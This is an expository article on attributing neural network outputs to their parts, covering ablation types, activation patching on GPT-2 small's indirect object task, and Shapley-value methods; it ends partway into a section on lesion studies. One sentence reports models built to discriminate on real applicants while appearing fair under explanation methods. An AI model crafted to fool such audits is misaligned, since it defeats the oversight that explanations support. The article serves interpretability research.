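# Attributing a neural network's output to its parts when features are superposed and components form circuits

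## What it means to attribute an output to parts of a network

Attribution divides the credit for a neural network's output among the parts that produced it. It gives each part a number, positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The parts may be in the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, or inside the network. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor could use them to see which region of a scan led a diagnostic network to its prediction.

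*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network's inputs. The definition uses a network F, an input x with entries x₁ to xₙ, and a second input x′, the baseline, which represents the absence of whatever x contains. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame something on a cause implicitly compare what happened with a case in which that cause was missing. For an image classifier, the paper suggests an all-black image as the baseline. Some methods, including the paper's own, also guarantee that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they account for the whole change in the output.

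The first widely used attributions for deep networks were saliency maps, which date from about 2013 and shade each pixel of an image by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each part of the input for a single prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Work on the inside of networks increased from 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 build on one another through the weights between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of analysis to a language model, GPT-2 small, and its example has been a test case since.

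### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In an example from the blog essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, four of them for the restaurant's name.

The model turns each token into a vector and keeps a running vector for each token position through all the layers, called the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that act on this vector. The first, the attention block, consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to bring in information from those positions. The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function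 to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two multiplications are the MLP neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Both blocks add their output to the residual stream and leave what was already there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the consequence as a sum. If h₀ is the starting vector at a position and the model has L layers, the final vector is

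h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where each Attn term is itself the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. After the last layer the model rescales h_L (a step known as layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.

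A logit is therefore the dot product of a fixed vector and a sum of component outputs, so it splits into one term per component. The split is slightly inexact because the rescaling factor depends on all the components at once, and researchers usually hold it constant for a given prompt. A more serious problem is that what an MLP in layer 9 adds depends on what the heads in layers 1 to 9 added before it, so its term in the sum may be due in large part to them.

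### Indirect object identification and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues studied sentences with the last word missing, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and chose it because it is a real piece of English grammar that a simple procedure can solve. The procedure outputs whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with random single-token names, places and objects.

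Their main score for this task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, by the definition of the softmax. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The correct name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI under a stricter criterion, which requires the model to produce the expected name as its next token. The two sets of prompts may differ somewhat, but the most likely reason for the gap is that GPT-2 small often ranks some third word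 above both names.

Measuring the logit difference between Mary and John has advantages for attribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the difference cancels anything that raises both names equally. A head that only signals "a name comes next" therefore gets no credit, which suits a study of how the model chooses between the two names. The difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the score, whatever the other components have done. If we measured probability instead, the credit for the same contribution would depend heavily on the other components. Suppose Mary and John were the only candidates and a head added 2 to the logit difference. If the difference had been −1, Mary's probability would rise from 27% to 73%, but if it had been 4,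 her probability would rise only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

The score rises when Mary's logit increases or John's decreases, which can mislead researchers who intervene on a model. If the model favours John, for instance because someone has tampered with the prompt, almost any damage that pushes its output towards uniform guessing will lower John's logit and look like a step towards the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each name's logit separately.

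### Three choices behind any attribution

To compute an attribution, one has to choose which units receive a score, which output score to divide among them, and what counts as a unit's absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that each of 26 existing methods can be specified by its choice of output score, its way of removing a unit, and its rule for summarizing the effects of many removals. They could take the units as given because they were concerned with the input. Attributing an output to parts inside the network requires choosing the units too.

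**Units.** On the IOI prompt, the units could be the tokens, the 144 heads, the individual MLP neurons, or whole layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much the same techniques work for inputs, internal components and training examples, though training examples raise separate problems. Scores for the tokens might show that the model's preference for Mary depends heavily on the second "John", but not which heads detect that John has appeared twice or how that information reaches the end of the sentence. Scores for the heads address those questions, but computing them requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell large models through an interface generally do not offer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at one layer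 and position, then moving to smaller units.

The logit difference is a suitable output score for a task with one right and one wrong answer. People often use the log probability of a single token when there is no natural wrong answer. A longer output has to be scored one token at a time. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* calculates that a six-token answer to an eight-token question requires 48 numbers. The choice of score can change which parts look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) intervened on the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts, and compared the effects at different token positions. In one version of the experiment, the last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference.

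Accuracy is an even cruder measure because it changes only when the top answer does. Most behaviours have many contributors, but accuracy gives all the credit to whichever one happens to change that answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise argues that, in experiments on IOI, the logit difference reflects an intervention's success better than the share of predictions it flips.

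Removing a part of a network requires choosing what to put in its place, because a network has no setting for a missing part. With tokens, one can delete a word or replace it with another. If a town is always replaced with another town, the score measures the contribution of that particular town but leaves out the contribution of mentioning a town at all. The choice of replacement also matters inside the model. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head supplies, including a constant amount that later layers may depend on, and Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the information that the head outputs a name but removes the information about which name.

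Once these three matters are settled, the output score is well defined even when only some of the units are intact. Call the set of intact units S and the resulting score v(S). Most of the methods that follow use this function v, called the value function. If every unit is intact, v gives the model's ordinary score, and if none is, it gives the baseline's score. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of intact heads, and an attribution has to summarize their scores in 144 numbers.

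An attribution also has to specify which prompts its scores cover. A score can describe one prompt or an average over a whole task. Some circuit researchers look for the parts that carry out a task across a dataset, while others trace a single answer. An average is steadier and more general, but it can hide effects that cancel out. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half averages zero, the same score as a head that does nothing.

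### What a list of numbers leaves out

The parts of a network often do not contribute separately to its output. A list with one number per part is easy to read, but it can lead readers to assume that each part has its own share.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same units, score and baseline. For example, a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and its output goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Setting either input alone back to 0 returns the output to 0, so this method credits each input with 1, and the credits add up to twice the change they are supposed to explain. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the effect of each small step. The first input is always the smaller along that line, so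 it gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own answer to the Shapley one is "somewhat subjective".

Suppose a function returns the larger of its two inputs, and both are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one input at a time gives both a score of zero, although together they account for the entire output. Similarly, some attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute little to the indirect object identification (IOI) task until other heads are disabled, and then partly compensate for the loss.

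The other difficulty is that a single part may have several functions. A feature, inside a network, is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the values its parts take on a given input). A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or in some work its features, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

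Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An attribution can correctly give this neuron a large score for an image without showing whether the network relied on a cat or a car. Connections are even more ambiguous. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations between features, and no score for that weight can separate them.

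## Ablation and activation patching

The most direct way to score a unit is to run the network with a substitute in its place and measure how far the output score moves. For one attention head of GPT-2 small on the IOI prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit difference between Mary and John.
2. Choose a value to stand for the head's absence.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again and, when the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with that value. All later layers then compute from the altered residual stream.
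4. Subtract the second logit difference from the first.

A head's ablation score is v(all heads) − v(all heads but this one), where v is the value function. If ablating the head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head scores 1. The later layers recompute their outputs after the ablation, so the score includes the head's effect through those layers as well as its direct effect on the logits. Scoring all 144 heads takes 145 runs per prompt.

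Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A transformer puts the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in one vector and then multiplies that vector by a matrix, which mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a natural way to program "zero out head h" sets entries to zero after this multiplication. By then every entry contains something from every head, so the drop in the score can't be attributed to any one head.

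### What to put in a unit's place

Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for a(x), the unit's activation on a prompt x. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses a(x′), the unit's activation on another prompt x′ drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation also uses a(x′), but x′ is a version of x that differs only in the respect under study, such as the same sentence with different names. Counterfactual ablation is also called activation patching, though some papers use that name for every kind of replacement.

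Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a fifth type. Optimal ablation holds the unit at whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ].

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the unit held at a, L measures the difference between the two, and E averages over the task's prompts. No formula gives a\*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

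Zero ablation also removes the constant part of a head's output, which mean ablation leaves in place. A head that outputs the same vector on every prompt therefore scores zero under mean ablation, even if later layers cannot work without that vector. Mean ablation is reasonable for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not for finding which heads the model needs to run.

Any replacement for a unit's value can harm the network's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the unit carried about the prompt, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may conflict with the network's other activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

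Zero has no special status as an activation value inside a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this about its zero ablations and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. But a unit's mean activation can also be a value it never takes. Suppose a unit's activation is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and later layers use only its absolute value. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0 and damages the output, while resampling sets it to +1 or −1 and leaves the output unchanged.

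*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers activations from other prompts for this reason. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, likewise note that each component then takes only values it would really take. The combination of values can still be new to the network, as when one head carries information about Alice while the others carry information about Mary and John. Matched prompts reduce this conflict, but someone has to write them, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may have no suitable ones.

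Optimal ablation does the least damage of any replacement that is independent of the prompt. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice cannot have a lower average loss than the best constant. Since all these replacements remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. However, the optimal constant may be a value that the unit never takes, and finding it requires an optimisation for every unit.

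They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. The second column below shows the median, across these units, of the damage under optimal ablation divided by the damage under each method. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the units matches the one from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Ablation | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
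|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Li and Janson argue that almost nine-tenths of the damage zero ablation does to the median unit comes from the inserted zero. The last column is weaker evidence because its standard is counterfactual ablation, and nobody knows the true ranking.

Resampling does more damage than mean ablation, and much of the difference may be because resampling changes the activation more. If damage grows with the square of the distance between the old and new values, resampling does twice as much damage on average as mean ablation, because E[(a − a′)²] = 2 Var(a).

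### Corrupting a unit and restoring it

Activation patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt might be the IOI sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt might be the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes John the right answer. An experimenter can copy activations from the run on either prompt into the run on the other.

Copying a unit's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the unit is necessary for the model's preference for Mary. If the preference remains, it did not depend on that unit alone. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

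For restoration, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that comes back:

restored share = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, then patching the unit has restored half of the gap between the two runs.

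Patching can only detect units that process whatever differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds units that process the landmark, while using an Italian translation finds units that process the language. Zero ablation would find units that matter for either, along with those that matter for completing the sentence at all. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

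Restoring one unit's activation can be enough to recover a behaviour that also depends on other units. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's saved activation from the clean run already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace".

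### Two units joined by OR or AND

The difference between the two directions is clearest with two parallel units, A and B. The score is 1 in an OR gate if at least one unit is intact, and in an AND gate only if both are.

| Gate | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Cost of removing either unit from the full model | Gain from adding either unit to the empty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
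| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OR gate behaves like the earlier function that returns the larger of its inputs. Removing either unit doesn't change the score, so both look unused. Adding either to the empty model gains the entire score, so each seems fully responsible. For the AND gate, removal gives each unit full credit and addition gives each none.

The total change to explain is 1 in both gates, but the two units' scores add up to either 0 or 2, so no single-unit ablation describes either gate. Running both tests distinguishes the gates but doesn't provide a rule for dividing the credit between the units. The Shapley value does divide it, giving each unit one half in both gates, but a separate interaction term is then needed to distinguish the gates.

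The two tests leave out many more values of v when there are more units. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, removing each head from the full model and adding each to the empty one uses only 290 values of v, a tiny fraction of the total.

Real networks contain both patterns. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a head that depends on an earlier head to an AND gate, and redundant backup heads to an OR gate. Zhang and Nanda found something closer to AND when they restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. Restoring a window of neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a step that none performs alone, or that a wider window blocks corrupted information from passing between the restored layers. They recommend patching single layers first.

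### How the corruption and the score affect the result

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate factual recall in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored activations a few layers at a time. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts and compared adding noise with swapping the subject for another real one, such as "The Colosseum". The effect of restoring activations peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was only a fifth to a half as high when they swapped subjects.

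They also tested both corruptions on the IOI heads, applying either noise or a swap to the second "John", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The set of detected heads differed between the two corruptions. With noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and looked for evidence in the name-mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after a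 swap, but only about half of it after noise. These checks cover a single task in a small model, and Zhang and Nanda call them tentative.

The results also depended on where the prompt was corrupted. Changing the second "John" traces which name is repeated, and it revealed at most one of the three main name movers. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" traces the names themselves, and it revealed all three with almost every method. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished hypothesis.

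Probability was a poor output score for detecting heads that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two such heads on this task. After a swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so that head was missed, although both were detected with the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, which was too low to detect either head.

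Both papers recommend using the logit difference as the metric and corrupting prompts by swapping in other real prompts rather than adding noise. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

### Rankings that change with the ablation

A ranking can be stable across prompts and still depend on the type of ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* scored 144 heads by zero ablation on two separate sets of prompts and found nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Ablating the five best heads from the first set also had a larger effect on the second set than ablating matched control heads. This rules out chance as the reason for their high scores, but does not show that another type of ablation would select the same five.

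In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the last-token output of each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks, either with zero or by swapping in the block's output on a similar prompt. For each replacement, they calculated an index: the average squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. On factual recall, the swap index ranked the first MLP 1st of 24, while a standard zero-ablation score ranked it 9th. For example, the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but swapping in the first MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place.

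The choice of the second prompt explains much of this. When the prompts differed in both subject and type of fact, the first MLP's swap index was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when they shared a type of fact, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. At the last token, this MLP therefore seems to carry mainly information about the type of fact the prompt asks for. On IOI, unlike on the factual prompts, zeroing this MLP did more damage than swapping it.

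At least part of the fall from 1st to 9th probably comes from how the scores summarise the effects, because an appendix to the paper reports that the squared index ranks the first MLP first under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation. Guo and colleagues also take a swap index 2.31 times the zero index as a sign that wrong content does more harm than no content. But by the arithmetic above, we would expect a ratio of 2 from any block whose output averages zero and affects the score linearly. The difference between the tasks is better evidence, because the same arithmetic applies to both.

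The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap well within the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The group therefore matters under both methods, but this doesn't show that the two would rank individual heads alike. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, found in preliminary tests that mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. It therefore relied on zero ablation and limited its claim to what happens when the heads are removed completely.

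In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the same choice can reorder whole circuits.

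## Shapley values for inputs and internal units

Removing a unit from the full model measures its effect in one context, and adding it to the empty model measures its effect in another. The Shapley value averages the unit's effect over these two contexts and all those in between. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. In attribution, the units are the players and v(S) is the payoff to the set S.

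Suppose we ablate every unit and then restore them one at a time in a random order. Each restoration changes the output score, and the change is that unit's marginal contribution in that order. A unit's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. For n units, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the units of S, and no others, come before i.

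With only two units, A and B, the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)],

which is the average of the gain from adding A to the empty model and the cost of removing it from the full one. These are 1 and 0 in the OR gate, and 0 and 1 in the AND gate, which is why every unit gets ½ in both. This is fair to interchangeable units but cannot tell redundancy from joint necessity. Larger gates make the gap starker. Ten units joined by OR get 1/10 each, and so do ten joined by AND, although the OR gate still works after losing nine units and the AND gate fails after losing one. Separating the two cases takes a Shapley interaction index, which scores groups of units.

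The Shapley formula gives each context size the same total weight. For a head in GPT-2 small, the effect of removing it from the intact model gets a weight of only 1/144, while half of the weight falls on models that lack at least half of their heads. Including these models lets the Shapley value detect backup heads, but much of a head's score may then reflect its effect on a model too damaged to do the task.

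### The axioms and what they leave open

The case for the Shapley value rests on four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two units get the same score if adding either one to any set of other units has the same effect.
- **Dummy:** a unit gets zero if adding it never changes v, whatever else is present.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each unit's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

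For a fixed v, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The scores from ablating one unit at a time satisfy the other three but violate efficiency in both gates.

Because Shapley values are additive, a head's value for the logit difference equals its value for Mary's logit minus its value for John's, so a researcher can examine the two names separately. Likewise, a head's score for a whole task is the average of its scores on the individual prompts.

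The axioms offer no help in choosing v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several published methods that all compute "the" Shapley value of an input feature and can give very different results. They differ mainly in what v(S) means when some features are absent:

| Version | v(S) for the input x |
|---|---|
| Baseline | the model's output with the absent features set to their values in one baseline input |
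| Random baseline | the same, averaged over baselines drawn from a dataset |
| Conditional | the model's average output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S |

The choice of baseline can change how credit is divided between features. Suppose a model multiplies two features, and both are 1 in the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (0, 1), the first gets 1 and the second gets 0, because the second has the same value in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as useful flexibility. If a bank has refused someone a loan, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age no credit and leaves only features the applicant could change.

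The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that outputs y² and never uses x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is 2.5. At one very rare point, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. Knowing either value is enough to identify that point, so x and y get 11.25 each. The dummy axiom still holds for v because learning x changes the expected output, but we can't infer from this whether the model uses x.

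They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts how diabetes progresses from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, yet the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise, enough to make every patient's values unique, gave all ten measurements identical conditional scores.

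Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a dispute over such indirect influence. A lender's model might use postcodes that closely track race without taking race itself as an input. An auditor may want race to receive some of the credit, but someone debugging the model's code probably would not.

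Replacing the absent features independently of the others avoids the issue but creates another. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Resampling the third input alone almost always produces a combination that did not occur in training, yet the model's output on that combination still counts toward the score. Other researchers have exploited this with models that discriminate when given real applicants but behave fairly on the artificial inputs, so the explanations look fair too. Ablation has the same problem when it combines activations that never occur together.

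### Duplicated features

Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant feature can change the credit given to features it doesn't duplicate. Suppose a model needs both A and B, so that each gets ½. If C is added as an exact copy of B, so that either one works with A, then A gets credit for the whole payoff whenever B or C comes before it. This happens in two-thirds of all orders, so A's Shapley value rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. A's score has risen by a third, although the output and what A does are unchanged. An attribution over attention heads would change in the same way if a network had two interchangeable copies of one head.

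*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) partly solves the problem when some causal relationships are known. It averages only over orders that place causes before their effects. If B causes C, B always comes before C, so C gets nothing and B gets the ⅓ that the two copies used to share. A keeps its ⅔ because it still comes after B in two of the three remaining orders. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores depend on how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

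Correlated features can also make feature rankings change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that some models perform about equally well but rely on different features. One training run may produce a model that relies on B and the next a model that relies on C, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. This matters for conclusions about the data or the training procedure, but much less for an analysis of one network with fixed weights.

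### Sampling orders

An exact Shapley value requires v for every possible set of units, which is out of reach even for the heads of GPT-2 small. In practice researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders:

1. Ablate all the units and record the output score.
2. Draw a random order of the units.
3. Restore the units in that order, run the model after each one, and credit the unit with the change in the score.
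4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orders, then average the credits for each unit.

The estimate is right on average. The credits from any single order add up to exactly v(all) − v(none) because the intermediate scores cancel, so efficiency holds for any number of sampled orders. The error in each unit's score shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. For 144 heads, 1,000 orders require about 143,000 runs per prompt, compared with 145 for ablating each head once.

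### SHAP applied to tokens

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version of v. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, fills in the absent features without regard to the ones that are present. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in the definition. KernelSHAP evaluates v on many sets of features, rather than sampling orders, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature. It weights the sets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every set.

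For a language model, the players are the tokens of the prompt and the score is usually the log probability of one chosen output token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which a model answers "No" with a probability of about 36%, or a log probability of −1.02. If absent tokens are deleted, the eight tokens' Shapley values add up to −1.02 minus the log probability of "No" after an empty prompt. A token with a positive value made "No" more likely on average.

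Eight tokens form 256 sets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values here. According to the essay, computing Shapley values for a prompt takes a couple of hundred model calls or more. A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ sets, so sampling is the only option.

Many of the sets don't form sensible text. One leaves only "the Kr?", and the model's response to that fragment counts towards the scores as much as any other. It helps to group tokens. The essay shows an analysis that treats the three tokens of "Palm Coast" as one player, so they are present or absent together, and whole sentences or paragraphs can also be players. Having fewer players also reduces the number of model calls, but the scores no longer show which token within a group mattered.

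Some companies don't release log probabilities for their models. One can still compute Shapley values from the model's top answer alone, but then a token gets credit only if its presence changes that answer.

### Filters as players: Neuron Shapley

The same formula works inside a network once the ablation method has fixed v, but the players should come from the whole network at once. Deep SHAP, a faster method that Lundberg and Lee also proposed, divides the credit layer by layer, so its scores can depend on the order in which the network computes a function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, against a baseline of 0. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, Deep SHAP gives the three inputs scores of ¼, ¼ and ½. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley value for the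 whole function is ⅓ for each input.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) was an early application of the method to a large network, the image classifier Inception-v3. The units were the network's 17,216 filters, each a set of neurons that share weights and detect the same pattern across the image. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a batch of images as the output score and held absent filters at their mean output. Going through the filters in a single order took more than 17,000 evaluations, so they looked for ways to reduce the computation.

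They first cut each order short. Once so many filters are missing that the network no longer works, adding or removing another makes almost no difference, so they counted those contributions as zero without measuring them. This reduced the computation by a factor of nearly ten.

Ghorbani and Zou also borrowed from multi-armed bandit algorithms, which use the results so far to decide what to sample next. They wanted to identify the 100 most important filters and did not need precise scores for the rest. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each filter's estimate and compares it with the estimate currently in 100th place. If the interval contains that value, the filter could be in or out of the top 100, so the algorithm samples it again. Otherwise, it skips the filter. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with roughly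 100,000 for plain sampling, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, for identifying filters important for recognising carousels. Removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy on carousels to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance reduced it to 40%. This test somewhat favours the Shapley value because it removes many filters together, and the Shapley value averages over models with many filters missing.

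Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to choose filters to remove. The smaller network, which classified faces by gender, was right on only 54.7% of Black women. They recomputed the scores with accuracy on a balanced set of faces as v, then removed the filters with the most negative values. This raised accuracy on Black women to 81.9% without any retraining. Removing filters from Inception-v3 in a similar way protected it against adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause errors, but only when the attackers did not know about the removal.

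Ghorbani and Zou also trained a second copy of the face classifier with dropout, which disables filters at random during training and so encourages redundancy among them. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero than in the original classifier, and removing the best filters reduced performance less, though removing the top 30 still ruined it.

### From brain lesions to experts in a language model

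Neuroscientists had encountered this problem earlier. Damaging one brain region at a time can fail to reveal what that region does, because another region may compensate. In 2004 Keinan and colleagues proposed multiperturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which estimates Shapley values from experiments that disable several regions or neurons together.

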